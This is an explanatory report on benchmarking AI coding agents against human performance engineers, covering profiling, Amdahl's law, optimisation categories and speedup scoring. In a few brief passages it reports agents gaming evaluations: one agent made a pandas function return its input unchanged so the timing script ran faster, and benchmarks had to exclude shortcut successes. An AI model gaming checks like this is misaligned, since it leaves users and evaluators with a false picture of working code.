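# How well AI coding agents optimise software compared with expert performance engineers

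## What does a performance engineer do, and what is a coding agent asked to do?

Performance engineers make correct programs run faster, or on less memory and hardware, without changing what they compute. They work on databases, search engines, scientific libraries and the programs that train and run AI models. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as labour-intensive work that requires specialised expertise and ranges from an application's logic down to the operating system and processor. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Since 2025 researchers have been measuring how much performance engineering these agents can do, usually by comparing an agent's change with the one a human expert made to the same program.

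Engineers state the result as a speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. A program that took ten seconds and now takes five has a speedup of 2×.

### Why correct code can be slow

Two programs can give the same answers, and so pass the same tests, while doing very different amounts of work. For example, a program that finds duplicates in a list of a million names can compare every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, or it can sort the list and compare only neighbouring names, which takes roughly 20 million.

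Steps also differ in how long they take. *Performance Hints* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2023), a guide by two Google engineers, estimates that a read from the processor's nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) takes about 0.5 nanoseconds, a read from main memory about 50, and a read of four kilobytes from a solid-state disk about 20,000. It also estimates that when a standard sorting method sorts a billion numbers, moving the data through memory takes about 7.5 seconds and branch mispredictions take another 75. A branch misprediction happens when the processor wrongly guesses the outcome of a comparison and has to throw away work, and nothing in the source code points to this lost time.

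Slow code often results from reasonable decisions. Many programmers write the simplest version first and plan to deal with speed later. Dean and Ghemawat object that a large system built this way loses a little time everywhere, so no single part stands out when someone looks for the cause. Using general-purpose code can also slow a program down. For example, a program may call a full pattern-matching engine when checking the first few letters would be enough.

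### The engineer's loop

A performance engineer starts from a workload, the particular program run or input whose speed matters. According to *SWE-FFICIENCY*, a benchmark of optimisation tasks (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), an expert needs only a report of a slow workload and the codebase to begin. Engineers often also write a microbenchmark, a small program that runs in seconds and times one routine. Dean and Ghemawat recommend microbenchmarks for quick feedback but warn that they can misrepresent the full system.

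The engineer next runs a profiler, which records where a program spends its time. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at fixed intervals, typically a hundred times a second, and notes which function is running and which functions called it. A function that appears in 60% of the samples accounts for about 60% of the time, and engineers call it a hotspot. For each function, profilers report self-time, which excludes time spent in the other functions it calls, and total time, which includes it. If self-time is high, the engineer can try to make the function itself faster. If total time is high but self-time is low, the engineer can try to speed up the functions it calls, or call it less often.

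Dan Luu's *Sampling v. tracing* describes a slow request that spent very little time executing and most of its time waiting for locks, which keep other threads away from shared data while one thread uses it. A profiler that samples only running code shows almost none of this waiting, so an engineer needs a trace of events over time to find the cause.

The engineer then forms a hypothesis about why the hotspot is slow. *How to benchmark* (Scherer, 2026), a guide for researchers, emphasises this step most because people readily invent explanations that flatter their own work. If version A seems faster than version B because of one function, Scherer advises profiling both to check that the function accounts for most of the difference. Another check is to put a slower version of the function into A and see whether A's advantage disappears.

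The engineer edits the code only after this, perhaps by replacing an algorithm, rearranging data in memory or spreading the work over several processor cores. The engineer then tests that the code is still correct. In a large codebase, someone has to work out which tests exercise the changed lines, which Ma and colleagues treat as part of the skill. Finally, the engineer measures again and repeats the process, since removing one hotspot exposes another.

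*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop on a real case in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. Much of NumPy is written in C, a compiled language that runs far faster than Python. The workload replaced text in an array of strings, and about 80% of the time went on allocating a small C object for each element. Python's built-in profiler cannot show this because it covers only the Python layer. An agent without this information stopped at a quick fix in Python. Given profiles that also covered the C code, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 submitted two Python-level fixes, wrote a dedicated C routine on its third attempt, and reached a speedup of 5.87× on its fourth and 5.85× on its fifth.

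### Amdahl's law

A rule from 1967, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, sets the limit on what any one edit can gain. If a part of the program takes a fraction p of the running time, and an engineer makes that part s times faster, the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a function takes 60% of a program's running time and becomes ten times faster, its share shrinks to 6% of the original time while the other 40% is unchanged. The whole program then runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times as fast. If a function takes 5% of the running time, even reducing its time to zero makes the program only about 1.05 times as fast.

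| Share of running time | Part made 2× faster | Part made 10× faster | Part removed altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 60% | 1.43× | 2.17× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

A modest improvement to code that takes up much of the running time can save more than a brilliant improvement to code that takes up little. This is why localisation, finding the function or layer where a change would save the most time, matters so much in comparisons of agents with experts. The formula can also be used to work out how much of the running time a change must have affected to produce a given speedup. Across the 102 tasks of GSO, a benchmark drawn from ten Python projects, Deng and colleagues report a median speedup of 2.43× for the human experts, which requires affecting at least 59% of the running time. In the NumPy case, removing the 80%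 hotspot completely would have given a 5× speedup, so the agent's C routine must also have reduced the time spent in the remaining 20%.

Some programs have no hotspot left. Dean and Ghemawat call the profile of such a program flat, and they advise taking many small gains seriously because twenty separate savings of 1% add up to a speedup of about 1.2×. Kennelly (2025), in *Performance Tip of the Week #90*, another guide from Google, recommends estimating the saving before starting, since engineers have more candidate projects than they have time to pursue.

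### Latency, throughput and noise

Making software faster can mean reducing its latency, the time one request takes from start to finish, or raising its throughput, the number of requests it completes in a given period. Dean and Ghemawat illustrate the difference with a web page that shows thumbnails of 30 images stored on disk. Reading each image takes about 15 milliseconds, so reading all 30 in sequence takes about 450. If the images are spread across hundreds of disks and the program reads them all at once, the user waits only about 15 milliseconds. The disks still do 450 milliseconds of work for every page, so when the disks are the limit, the system can serve no more pages per second than before. Shrinking the images on disk improves both latency and throughput.

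Both quantities are hard to measure because the same program takes a different time on each run. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes as the operating system's scheduling, the contents of the caches, and competition for memory from other programs. A processor also slows down when it gets hot. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) showed that seemingly innocuous details of an experiment's set-up can lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Scherer summarises the result by saying that a different Unix username can shift a measurement by 10%. The variation can be larger on rented cloud machines, and *AdapBench* (2026) cites measurements in which the speed of one unchanged workload varied by up to 15% over several months.

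Repeating the run and taking an average does not fully solve this. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, argues that the hidden state of a machine biases every run in a session, so the average converges on the wrong number. He recommends comparing the old and new versions within the same experiment instead of relying on absolute times. If the bias affects both programs alike, it cancels in the difference.

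Careful measurement matters more when the gain is small. Scherer runs his benchmarks on his own computer and sometimes checks his email meanwhile, because he thinks human error does more damage than noise. He is surely right for a speedup of 3×, but noise could account for all of a 2% gain, or for the gap between 5.87× and 5.85×. A speedup also depends on the machine. Chen and colleagues reran 740 expert changes from three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, and 609 of them beat the original code every time. Most of the rest came from SWE-Perf, where the typical expert change barely affects the running time.

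### What a coding agent is

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text, and a surrounding program acts on it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's agent Codex. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The run ends when the model replies with a final message. One task can take hundreds of these steps. The text keeps growing, but the model can take in only a limited amount, so the agent must eventually summarise or discard earlier parts. A raw profile of thousands of lines can take up space needed for more important facts.

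The program surrounding the model is called the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as including the loop, the tools and the guardrails. The harness, or the researcher who configures it, also limits the agent's time, actions and computing resources. Ma and colleagues allowed each agent three hours per task and at most 100 actions, on four virtual processor cores.

The harness a model runs in affects its results. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks in two harnesses, OpenCode and Codex. The speedup on a program that scans an index was 21.1× in OpenCode and 14.5× in Codex, and on one data-processing engine it was 11.1× in OpenCode and 3.0× in Codex. Codex did better on other tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be luck, but a score for GPT-5.5 is incomplete unless it names the harness.

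### How the task differs from fixing a bug

Most evaluations of coding agents have used bug fixing. The agent receives a codebase and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if tests that failed before now pass. In an optimisation task, the agent receives a codebase, a script that runs a slow workload, and an instruction to make the script faster without breaking anything. The relevant tests all pass at the start, so an agent that changes nothing still passes them, with a speedup of 1×.

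Success in optimisation is a matter of degree, and nothing in the task marks when the work is finished. Someone fixing a bug can stop when the failing test passes, but someone who has made a program 1.5× faster has no such signal, because the same workload might allow 1.6× or 50×. Cui and colleagues add that the agent has to run the program to find out, rather than only read the source, and that it has to keep track of the goal and its earlier measurements over a long session.

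Experienced engineers stop optimising when they judge that little improvement is possible, or that the next gain would not be worth the effort. Luu, who has worked on processors and search engines, recalls weighing 2% optimisations against the days needed to verify them. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* he estimates that agents have cut the human time for such checks by a factor of a thousand or more, which makes many optimisations worth trying that weren't before.

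Agents have been poor at deciding when to stop optimising. Deng and colleagues found that they tend to finish once the tests pass and some speedup is visible, even when a much larger one is possible. Tristan Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes the same behaviour on a problem that Anthropic uses to hire performance engineers. Claude Opus 4.5 made good progress for under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory bandwidth ruled out anything faster. Most human candidates reach the same conclusion. When Hume told the model what score was possible, it found the trick that gets round the limit.

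### What "matching an expert" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, and an agent can pass by one and fail by another.

Matching an expert can mean matching one merged patch, a change that an engineer wrote and the project accepted. SWE-fficiency and GSO both work this way, dividing the agent's speedup by the engineer's. The method scales to hundreds of tasks and uses real code. But the engineer may have stopped early because they ran out of time or wanted to keep the code readable, so an agent can beat the patch without being better than the engineer.

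Matching an expert can mean doing as well as a person given the same problem and the same number of hours. Anthropic's hiring test allows this comparison, with a limit of four hours at first and two later. A short limit favours the agent because, by Hume's account, people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. The person may also use AI. The best human result within two hours, which Opus 4.5 equalled, came from a candidate who relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

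Or it can mean matching the best specialist with no time limit. Hume reported in January 2026 that the fastest human solution to the hiring problem was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computation. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

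## What kinds of optimisation are there, and what does each demand?

An agent could match an expert at replacing a slow search and still be much worse at arranging data for a particular processor. An average score over many tasks hides that difference, so the table below sorts optimisations into eight categories by what the engineer changes. Each row shows a line of code before and after, mostly in Python.

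| Category | What the engineer changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The method of finding the answer | `a.index(x)` | `bisect_left(a, x)` |
| Data structure | The form in which the program holds its data | `seen = []` | `seen = set()` |
| Memory and data movement | Where data sits, and how often the program copies or fetches it | `a = a + b` | `np.add(a, b, out=a)` |
| Caching and reuse | Whether the program keeps answers it has already computed | `def price(id):` | `@cache` on the line above |
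| Removal of unneeded work | Steps that do not affect the result | `len([x for x in xs if bad(x)]) > 0` | `any(bad(x) for x in xs)` |
| Parallelism | How much work runs at the same time | `[f(x) for x in files]` | `list(pool.map(f, files))` |
| Machine-specific tuning | The fit between the code and one processor or compiler | `gcc prog.c` | `gcc -O3 -march=native prog.c` |
| Input/output and data access | Requests to disks, networks and databases | One query per customer | One query for all customers |

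Both lines in the first row find the position of x in a sorted list. `a.index(x)` checks the items one by one, up to a million times in a list of a million, while `bisect_left` keeps halving the range and needs about 20 checks. Python also goes item by item to check whether a list contains a value, but for a set it calculates where the value should be. `np.add(a, b, out=a)` writes the sum over the old array instead of allocating a new one. The flag `-march=native` lets the compiler use every instruction that the machine's processor supports, including vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Vector instructions are also a kind of parallelism, but they are listed here under machine-specific tuning because their width and speed differ between processors.

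### Published classifications

Programmers made lists like this long before language models existed. Jon Bentley's book *Writing Efficient Programs* (1982) set out 27 rules under six headings: trading space for time, trading time for space, loops, logic, procedures and expressions. Storing an answer for reuse, for example, trades space for time. Most of the rules apply to a short stretch of source code, and compilers now apply several automatically, such as moving a constant calculation out of a loop.

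Peng, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *SysLLMatic*, compiled a larger catalogue for a language model to consult while optimising code. They took 28 techniques from three textbooks on performance and 30 more from 110 research papers, then merged and filtered them down to 43 patterns. The patterns fall into seven categories: algorithms, control flow and branching, memory and data locality, loop transformations, input/output, data structures, and "code smells", meaning clumsy structure worth simplifying. No category covers spreading work over several processor cores, but the algorithms category does include instruction-level parallelism, in which one core overlaps several operations.

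In a 2026 study, Peng and colleagues, members of the same group, found gaps in the catalogue when they used it to label 407 performance-related pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They added 17 patterns, deleted one and edited five, bringing the total to 59. They also created two categories, one for build, compilation and infrastructure and one for networks, databases and data access. These cover how a project compiles its code and the other systems the code has to wait for, both of which are easy to miss in a textbook example.

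Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the 498 expert patches in SWE-fficiency and show that they were varied. The model put each patch into one of eight categories or marked it as unknown. The categories are algorithms and data structures; memory; concurrency and parallelism (including vector instructions); input/output and storage; code simplification; compiler and low-level tuning; configuration; and caching. Under the rules for close calls, a patch that changes the algorithm and adds a cache to support it counts as algorithmic. A patch that removes copies counts as input/output if the main aim was fewer calls to the operating system, and as memory otherwise. The model also had to prefer software explanations and ignore the hardware unless the patch cited it, so its labels probably undercount machine-specific gains.

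This report groups optimisations into eight categories. It separates data structures from algorithms, as SysLLMatic does, and gives caching and parallelism their own categories, as Ma and colleagues do. Configuration changes have no category of their own and are classified by their effect, so a larger read buffer counts as input/output.

### One program, several categories

Matrix multiplication shows how these kinds of change combine. To compute each entry of the result, a program multiplies the entries in a row of the first matrix by the matching entries in a column of the second, then adds the products. For two 4096-by-4096 matrices, this takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

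Charles Leiserson and six co-authors used this example in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, published in *Science* in 2020. For a long time, programmers could write slow code to save development time because faster chips made up for it. According to MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the article argued that future gains will have to come from better software, new algorithms and simpler hardware. The article's final version of the matrix program ran more than 62,000 times as fast as the first, which was in plain Python.

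MIT's performance engineering course teaches the same example with its own measurements. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), a lecture by one of the article's co-authors, lists the running time of every step on a rented server with 18 processor cores.

| Version | Category of the step | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | | 21,041.67 | | 1× |
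| Java | Removal of unneeded work | 2,387.32 | 8.8× | 9× |
| C | Removal of unneeded work | 1,155.77 | 2.1× | 18× |
| C with loops reordered | Memory and data movement | 177.68 | 6.5× | 118× |
| + compiler optimisation flags | Machine-specific tuning | 54.63 | 3.3× | 385× |
| + parallel loops | Parallelism | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× |
| + divide and conquer | Memory and data movement | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× |
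| + vector instructions from the compiler | Machine-specific tuning | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× |
| + vector instructions by hand | Machine-specific tuning | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× |

On every pass through the loop, the Python interpreter reads each statement, works out what it means, carries it out and updates its records. A C compiler translates the program once, before it runs, so moving to C removes work that isn't part of the matrix calculation.

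The reordered loops do exactly the same arithmetic. C stores a matrix row by row, and the processor fetches memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers. The original innermost loop moved down a column of the second matrix, so each step landed in a different block. Swapping the two inner loops makes the program read along rows and use all eight numbers. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025), the course's opening lecture, 7.7% of memory accesses missed the processor's largest cache with the original order and 1.0% with the new one. The worst of the six possible orders missed 15.4% of the time and took 3,057 seconds, 17 times as long as the best. Another remedy is to copy the second matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In Algorithmica's *Matrix Multiplication*, a tutorial on the same problem, this makes the program about 30% faster despite the extra work of copying.

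Because no entry of the result depends on another, running the loops in parallel on 18 cores gave an 18× gain, the most one could expect. The next step, divide and conquer, splits each matrix into quarters and turns one large multiplication into eight smaller ones, repeatedly, until the pieces fit in the caches. An engineer could instead cut the matrices into blocks of a fixed size, but three levels of cache would require twelve nested loops and three block sizes, according to lecture slides from UC Riverside, and the sizes are easy to get wrong when other programs share the cache. The recursive version does not need to be tuned to the cache sizes.

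None of these steps changes the algorithm. All nine versions do the same 137 billion operations, although mathematicians have known methods that need fewer since 1969. The final version reached about 42% of the machine's theoretical peak.

The last steps depend heavily on the processor, as Schardl found on a newer machine with 48 cores. The compiler's best vector code took 0.82 seconds there, and hand-written vector code took 0.052. The hand-written version kept a small block of the result in registers, the processor's fastest storage, while adding to it, which roughly halved the reads from the nearest cache. Schardl then tried a design that halved the reads again by loading several numbers at once and shuffling them within the registers, but it was slower, at 0.063 seconds. On that processor, a single execution port, one of the few channels through which a core issues operations, handles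 every shuffle and part of the arithmetic. Intel's documentation indicates that later processors can run some shuffles on other ports, so the second design might be faster than the first on those processors.

Small choices in measurement also changed the ranking. The course had timed one multiplication per run of the program, and the hand-written code (0.39 seconds) narrowly beat Intel's library (0.41 seconds). But the first call to a matrix routine is slower than later ones. When the program repeated the multiplication many times, Intel's library took about 0.30 seconds per multiplication, while the hand-written code stayed at about 0.39.

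### What each category demands

The matrix example is unusually convenient because the input is fixed, the answer is easy to check, and nothing else depends on how the program arranges its data. Optimising most software requires knowledge that isn't in the source code, and that knowledge differs by the kind of optimisation.

| Category | What the optimiser must know | How to check the gain | Typical wait for a result | How correctness can break |
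|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Source code and rough input size | Time it at several input sizes | Seconds | Ties, empty inputs or rounding come out differently |
| Data structure | Source code and which operations the workload uses most | Time it on inputs of typical size | Seconds to minutes | The new structure loses the order of items, or duplicates |
| Memory and data movement | Source code, data size and cache sizes | Running time and counts of cache misses | Seconds to minutes | One part overwrites an array that another part still needs |
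| Caching and reuse | How often the workload repeats a request | Share of real requests that the cache answers | Seconds in a test, days in service | The cache returns an out-of-date answer |
| Removal of unneeded work | Source code and what callers rely on | Profile before and after | Seconds | The skipped step mattered in a rare case |
| Parallelism | Which steps share data, and the number of cores | Time it on one core, then two, four and so on | Seconds to minutes | Two cores change the same data at once |
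| Machine-specific tuning | The processor and the compiler | Repeated timing on the target machine | Seconds | The program crashes on older processors, or rounds differently |
| Input/output and data access | Real data volumes and the speed of disks and networks | Count the requests, then time a realistic system | Minutes to days | A crash loses or reorders data not yet saved |

The waits are rough estimates for a program of moderate size, and a slow program can lengthen any of them. Running all six loop orders of the C matrix program once takes about 2.4 hours. Testing 512-by-512 matrices instead would save time, but the three matrices total only 6 megabytes and would fit in that machine's 25-megabyte cache, which would hide much of the effect of loop order.

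Some optimisations are visible in the source code. A loop that searches a list inside another loop is an obvious candidate if the input can grow large. Other optimisations depend on how the code runs. Of the four sample entries that Peng and colleagues published from the SysLLMatic catalogue, one, removing a condition that depends only on the loop's counter, requires only reading the loop. The other three rely on measurements from the processor. One of these advises replacing a branch with extra arithmetic when the processor mispredicts it more than 5% of the time, and the same line of code can fall on either side of that threshold depending on the data.

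Other changes require the optimiser to know which inputs matter. Ma and colleagues point to a change in NumPy that speeds up operations on small arrays but adds overhead for large ones. The maintainers merged it because slow operations on small arrays were a common complaint. The maintainers of pandas, a Python library for tables of data, did the opposite, accepting extra overhead on short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. Both decisions look reasonable, and both rest on what the maintainers knew about their users, not on the code alone.

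Correctness is also harder to check for some kinds of optimisation than for others. A wrong sorting method usually fails an ordinary test. A race condition, in which the result depends on which of two cores reaches shared data first, may pass the same test a thousand times and then fail. Caching errors can also go unnoticed, since a test that requests each value only once will never receive a stale one. Removing unneeded work is risky too, because the optimiser may misjudge what is unneeded. In one SWE-fficiency task, an agent changed a pandas function that applies a calculation to each group of rows so that it returned its input unchanged, and the timing script still ran, much faster than before.

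Layered software is also harder to optimise because the inefficiencies of general-purpose code multiply across layers. According to MIT CSAIL, if each layer is 80% as efficient as purpose-built code, a program with twenty layers runs about a hundred times slower than it could. To recover that speed, an engineer has to redesign several layers together and know what each one guarantees to the code above it.

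### How reliably people and models can sort patches

Any claim that agents are better at one category than another depends on the labels. In their study of pull requests, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro classify every change separately, then measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two labellers agree on 70% of patches and would agree on 25% by chance, their kappa is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

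With the original 43 patterns, the two models' kappa for the broad category was 0.53 on agents' pull requests and only 0.42 on people's. The revised catalogue raised these to 0.62 and 0.61, but kappa for the exact pattern was still only 0.47 for both. Two researchers then labelled the cases on which the models had disagreed, and their kappa for the category was 0.60 on agents' changes and 0.66 on people's. Since they saw only the difficult cases, they would probably have agreed more often over the whole set. Even where the models had agreed, a check of 20 pull requests found an error rate of 10%. The labellers also concluded that 50 of the 407 pull requests made no meaningful difference to performance.

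The SWE-fficiency labels have had less scrutiny and come from a single, older model. Ma and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 by reading the model's label and explanation and confirming them. Reviewers are more likely to accept a plausible explanation than to arrive at it independently, so this check is weaker evidence than agreement between two blind labellers. SWE-fficiency uses the labels only to show that its tasks are diverse, which seems a reasonable use of them.

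Much of the disagreement between labellers arises because one patch can fit several categories. One expert change to pandas made a comparison 20.5 times as fast by building the result directly from an array of values and a mask marking the missing ones, instead of first converting everything into general Python objects. The new code allocates less memory, skips an unnecessary conversion and keeps the work in fast compiled routines, so three careful labellers could correctly choose three different categories. Labels this loose can still support a comparison of broad proportions, such as the finding by Peng and colleagues that agents and people favour similar categories, but not fine distinctions between neighbouring categories.

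### Where agents should do well and badly

The different demands of these categories suggest some predictions about agents, but results by category could contradict any of them.

Agents should do best where a well-known pattern is visible in the source and a test takes seconds. That covers most removal of unneeded work and simple changes of algorithm and data structure. Language models have read many examples of such fixes, but some evidence suggests they do not always apply what they have read. When Peng and colleagues gave a language model the SysLLMatic catalogue to consult, its optimisations of large Java programs improved on four of five measures, by up to 49%, compared with the same system without the catalogue.

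Agents should also do well where measurement is fast and exact enough for search. Machine-specific tuning of a small routine is the clearest case, and the most informative, because it separates the benefit of measurement from the benefit of recognising patterns. Source code contains almost no information about execution ports or clock speeds, so an agent that relied on recognising patterns would do poorly. An agent that can run a 0.05-second program hundreds of times can find out that the shuffle design is slower by testing it, without having to predict it. If agents turn out to be strong at this kind of tuning for machines they can measure, and much weaker for machines they can't, then feedback matters more than knowledge.

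Agents are likely to do worst on optimisations whose gain depends on workloads they never see, such as caching, input/output and choosing whether to favour small or large inputs. An agent given one slow script can only fit its changes to that script. Scoring it on the same script will not reveal the problem, so testing this prediction requires a holdout workload, a test input kept from the agent.

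Redesign across layers should be hard as well, even when the workload is known. It includes changing a memory layout that dozens of files depend on, and making old code parallel when its parts share data. The program may be slower or broken until such a change is complete, so an agent that stops at the first visible speedup would rarely finish one.

If agents trailed experts by as much on a single routine with an exact timer as on redesigns that span several layers, neither quick feedback nor visible patterns would explain the gap. Only large differences between categories are a fair test, because labellers often confuse neighbouring ones. A small difference between results for algorithms and data structures, for instance, would mean very little.

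## How is an agent's speedup compared with an expert's?

Most benchmarks score each task in the same way. Researchers find a change an engineer made to speed up a real project, restore the code to its state before the change, and ask an agent to make it faster. They compare the agent's speedup with the speedup from the engineer's change, called the reference patch, which the agent doesn't see.

### Building tasks from merged patches

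Few changes to a software project are about speed, so Ma and colleagues had to filter 96,457 pull requests merged into nine Python projects to find the 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency. They first kept those that mentioned terms such as "speedup" or "benchmark" and did not change the project's tests, because a change that comes with new tests usually adds new behaviour. This left 9,257. Next they discarded changes that altered only comments or documentation, and changes to code that no existing test ran, which left 1,041. Two of the researchers wrote a timing script for each of these by hand, following the engineer's own demonstration where there was one, which took about 200 hours. Finally they ran each script on the old and the new code, and kept a task if the average running time fell by more than twice the standard deviation of the new times.

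*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used language models for more of the work. A model picked out commits (recorded changes to a codebase) that seemed to be about performance, then wrote test programs that time the affected code and save its output. Running these programs before and after a commit showed whether the code got faster and whether its output stayed the same. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and settled on 102 tasks. They reworked or removed some that a model could solve just by storing the answers to earlier calls. About 60% of the tasks need changes outside Python, and the median reference patch edits 108 lines.

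For *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 102,241 pull requests and timed each project's existing unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. They kept 140 changes that made at least one of these tests reliably faster.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Code that the benchmark times | Test programs written by a language model | The project's unit tests | One script per task, written by hand |
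| What the agent receives | One of the test programs | A list of functions to speed up | The script |
| Gain required of the expert's patch | 1.2× on each test, or 1.1× if the task has few tests | More than 5%, with statistical support | More than twice the standard deviation |
| Agent's score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's performance | Average reduction in running time | Average ratio of the agent's speedup to the expert's |

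### The 95% rule

On GSO, an agent succeeds at a task if its patch passes the correctness checks and the program runs at least 95% as fast as it does with the expert's patch. Most tasks have several tests, so the results need combining. For each test, Shetty and colleagues divide the running time with the expert's patch by the running time with the agent's. They then take the harmonic mean of these ratios, which for n ratios s₁ to sₙ is

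n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

They use the harmonic mean because more familiar averages can hide a severe slowdown. Suppose a patch makes one test ten times slower, a speedup of 0.1, and another 1,000 times faster. The arithmetic mean of the two speedups is about 500. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 10, so the patch still looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean is 2 / (10 + 0.001), or about 0.2, which counts the patch as a slowdown.

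The harmonic mean matches what a user would experience. If each test originally took one second, the pair took two seconds before the patch and takes just over ten with it, so the program runs at about a fifth of its old speed. In general, the harmonic mean gives the overall speedup of a workload that originally spent equal time on every test. The choice of mean can also decide ordinary cases. If an agent's code is twice as fast as the expert's on one test and 0.6 times as fast on another, the arithmetic mean is 1.3 but the harmonic mean is 0.92, so the agent fails.

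Opt@K is the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Opt@1 is the closest to what a user gets from a single run. A larger K assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt. A user could easily time ten patches, but would need GSO's correctness checks to know which were safe. Failures also tend to repeat on the same tasks, so extra attempts help less than they would if each were independent. The early models that Shetty and colleagues tested succeeded on under 5% of tasks with one attempt and about 15% with ten, whereas ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed on about 40%.

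A patch adds 0.98 points to a score out of 100 whether it reaches 95% or 500% of the expert's performance, but a patch at 94% adds nothing. The threshold is adjustable, and GSO's public leaderboard shows how scores change with it. A separate column on the leaderboard excludes successes that depended on shortcuts. Such shortcuts led Cui and colleagues to call raw speedup unsafe as a score.

### The speedup ratio

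Ma and colleagues chose a graded score for SWE-fficiency because pass rates barely distinguish systems when nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. Their speedup ratio (SR) is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made a program 5× faster and the agent made it 1.2× faster, SR is 1.2/5, or 0.24. The original running time appears in both speedups and cancels, so SR is also the running time with the expert's patch divided by the running time with the agent's. If the program originally took 100 seconds, it would take 20 with the expert's patch and about 83 with the agent's, and 20/83 is again 0.24.

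If an agent submits nothing, or its patch breaks a test, the benchmark treats the program as unchanged, so the agent's speedup is 1 and SR is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. A failure therefore scores lower when the expert's speedup is larger. A broken patch scores 0.72 on a task where the expert reached 1.38×, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working patch, with a speedup of 2.3×, scored 0.11 on the pandas comparison where the expert reached 20.5×. The largest expert speedup in the collection is about 249,000×, and a failure on that task would give an SR of 0.000004. Ma and colleagues raise any SR below 0.001 to 0.001 to keep such values from dominating the average.

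The overall score for N tasks is the harmonic mean of these ratios:

N / (sum over all tasks of 1/max(SR, 0.001))

A task at parity adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, and a task at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matches the expert on 497 tasks and falls to the floor on one therefore scores 498 / (497 + 1,000), or about 0.33. Even if it made the other 497 programs infinitely fast, it would score just under 0.5. Beating the expert changes the sum much less than trailing by the same factor, since an SR of 10 takes 0.9 off the sum and an SR of 0.1 adds 9.

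The choice of average can reverse a ranking. The table compares that agent with another that reaches exactly half the expert's speedup on every task.

| Summary of the 498 ratios | Parity on 497 tasks, floor on one | Half the expert's speedup on all |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.986 | 0.5 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of tasks at 95% or more | 99.8% | 0% |
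| Harmonic mean with a floor of 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Only the harmonic mean puts the second agent ahead.

### Replaying the experts' patches

All of these scores assume that the expert's patch makes the program faster. Chen and colleagues tested this by replaying 740 reference patches on four machine types, two with Intel processors and two with AMD. They ran each patch in three rounds on each type, for twelve replays per patch. They checked whether the patch beat the original code every time, and whether it also met the benchmark's rule for including the task.

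| Benchmark | Reference patches | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

Requiring a task to pass all twelve replays is strict, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude usable tasks. The requirement is particularly strict for GSO, whose rule applies to each test separately. A task with five tests that each independently met the 1.2× threshold in 98% of replays would pass all twelve replays only about 30% of the time. Most of GSO's patches still produced large gains. A few tasks did not run at all, including one whose processor instructions did not work on every machine.

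The variation in SWE-Perf's timings was 43 times as large as its median gain, even though its timings were steadier than those of the other two benchmarks. Their typical standard deviation was 1.41 percentage points, against 3.81 for GSO and 2.41 for SWE-fficiency. On 101 of the 138 SWE-Perf tasks that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero.

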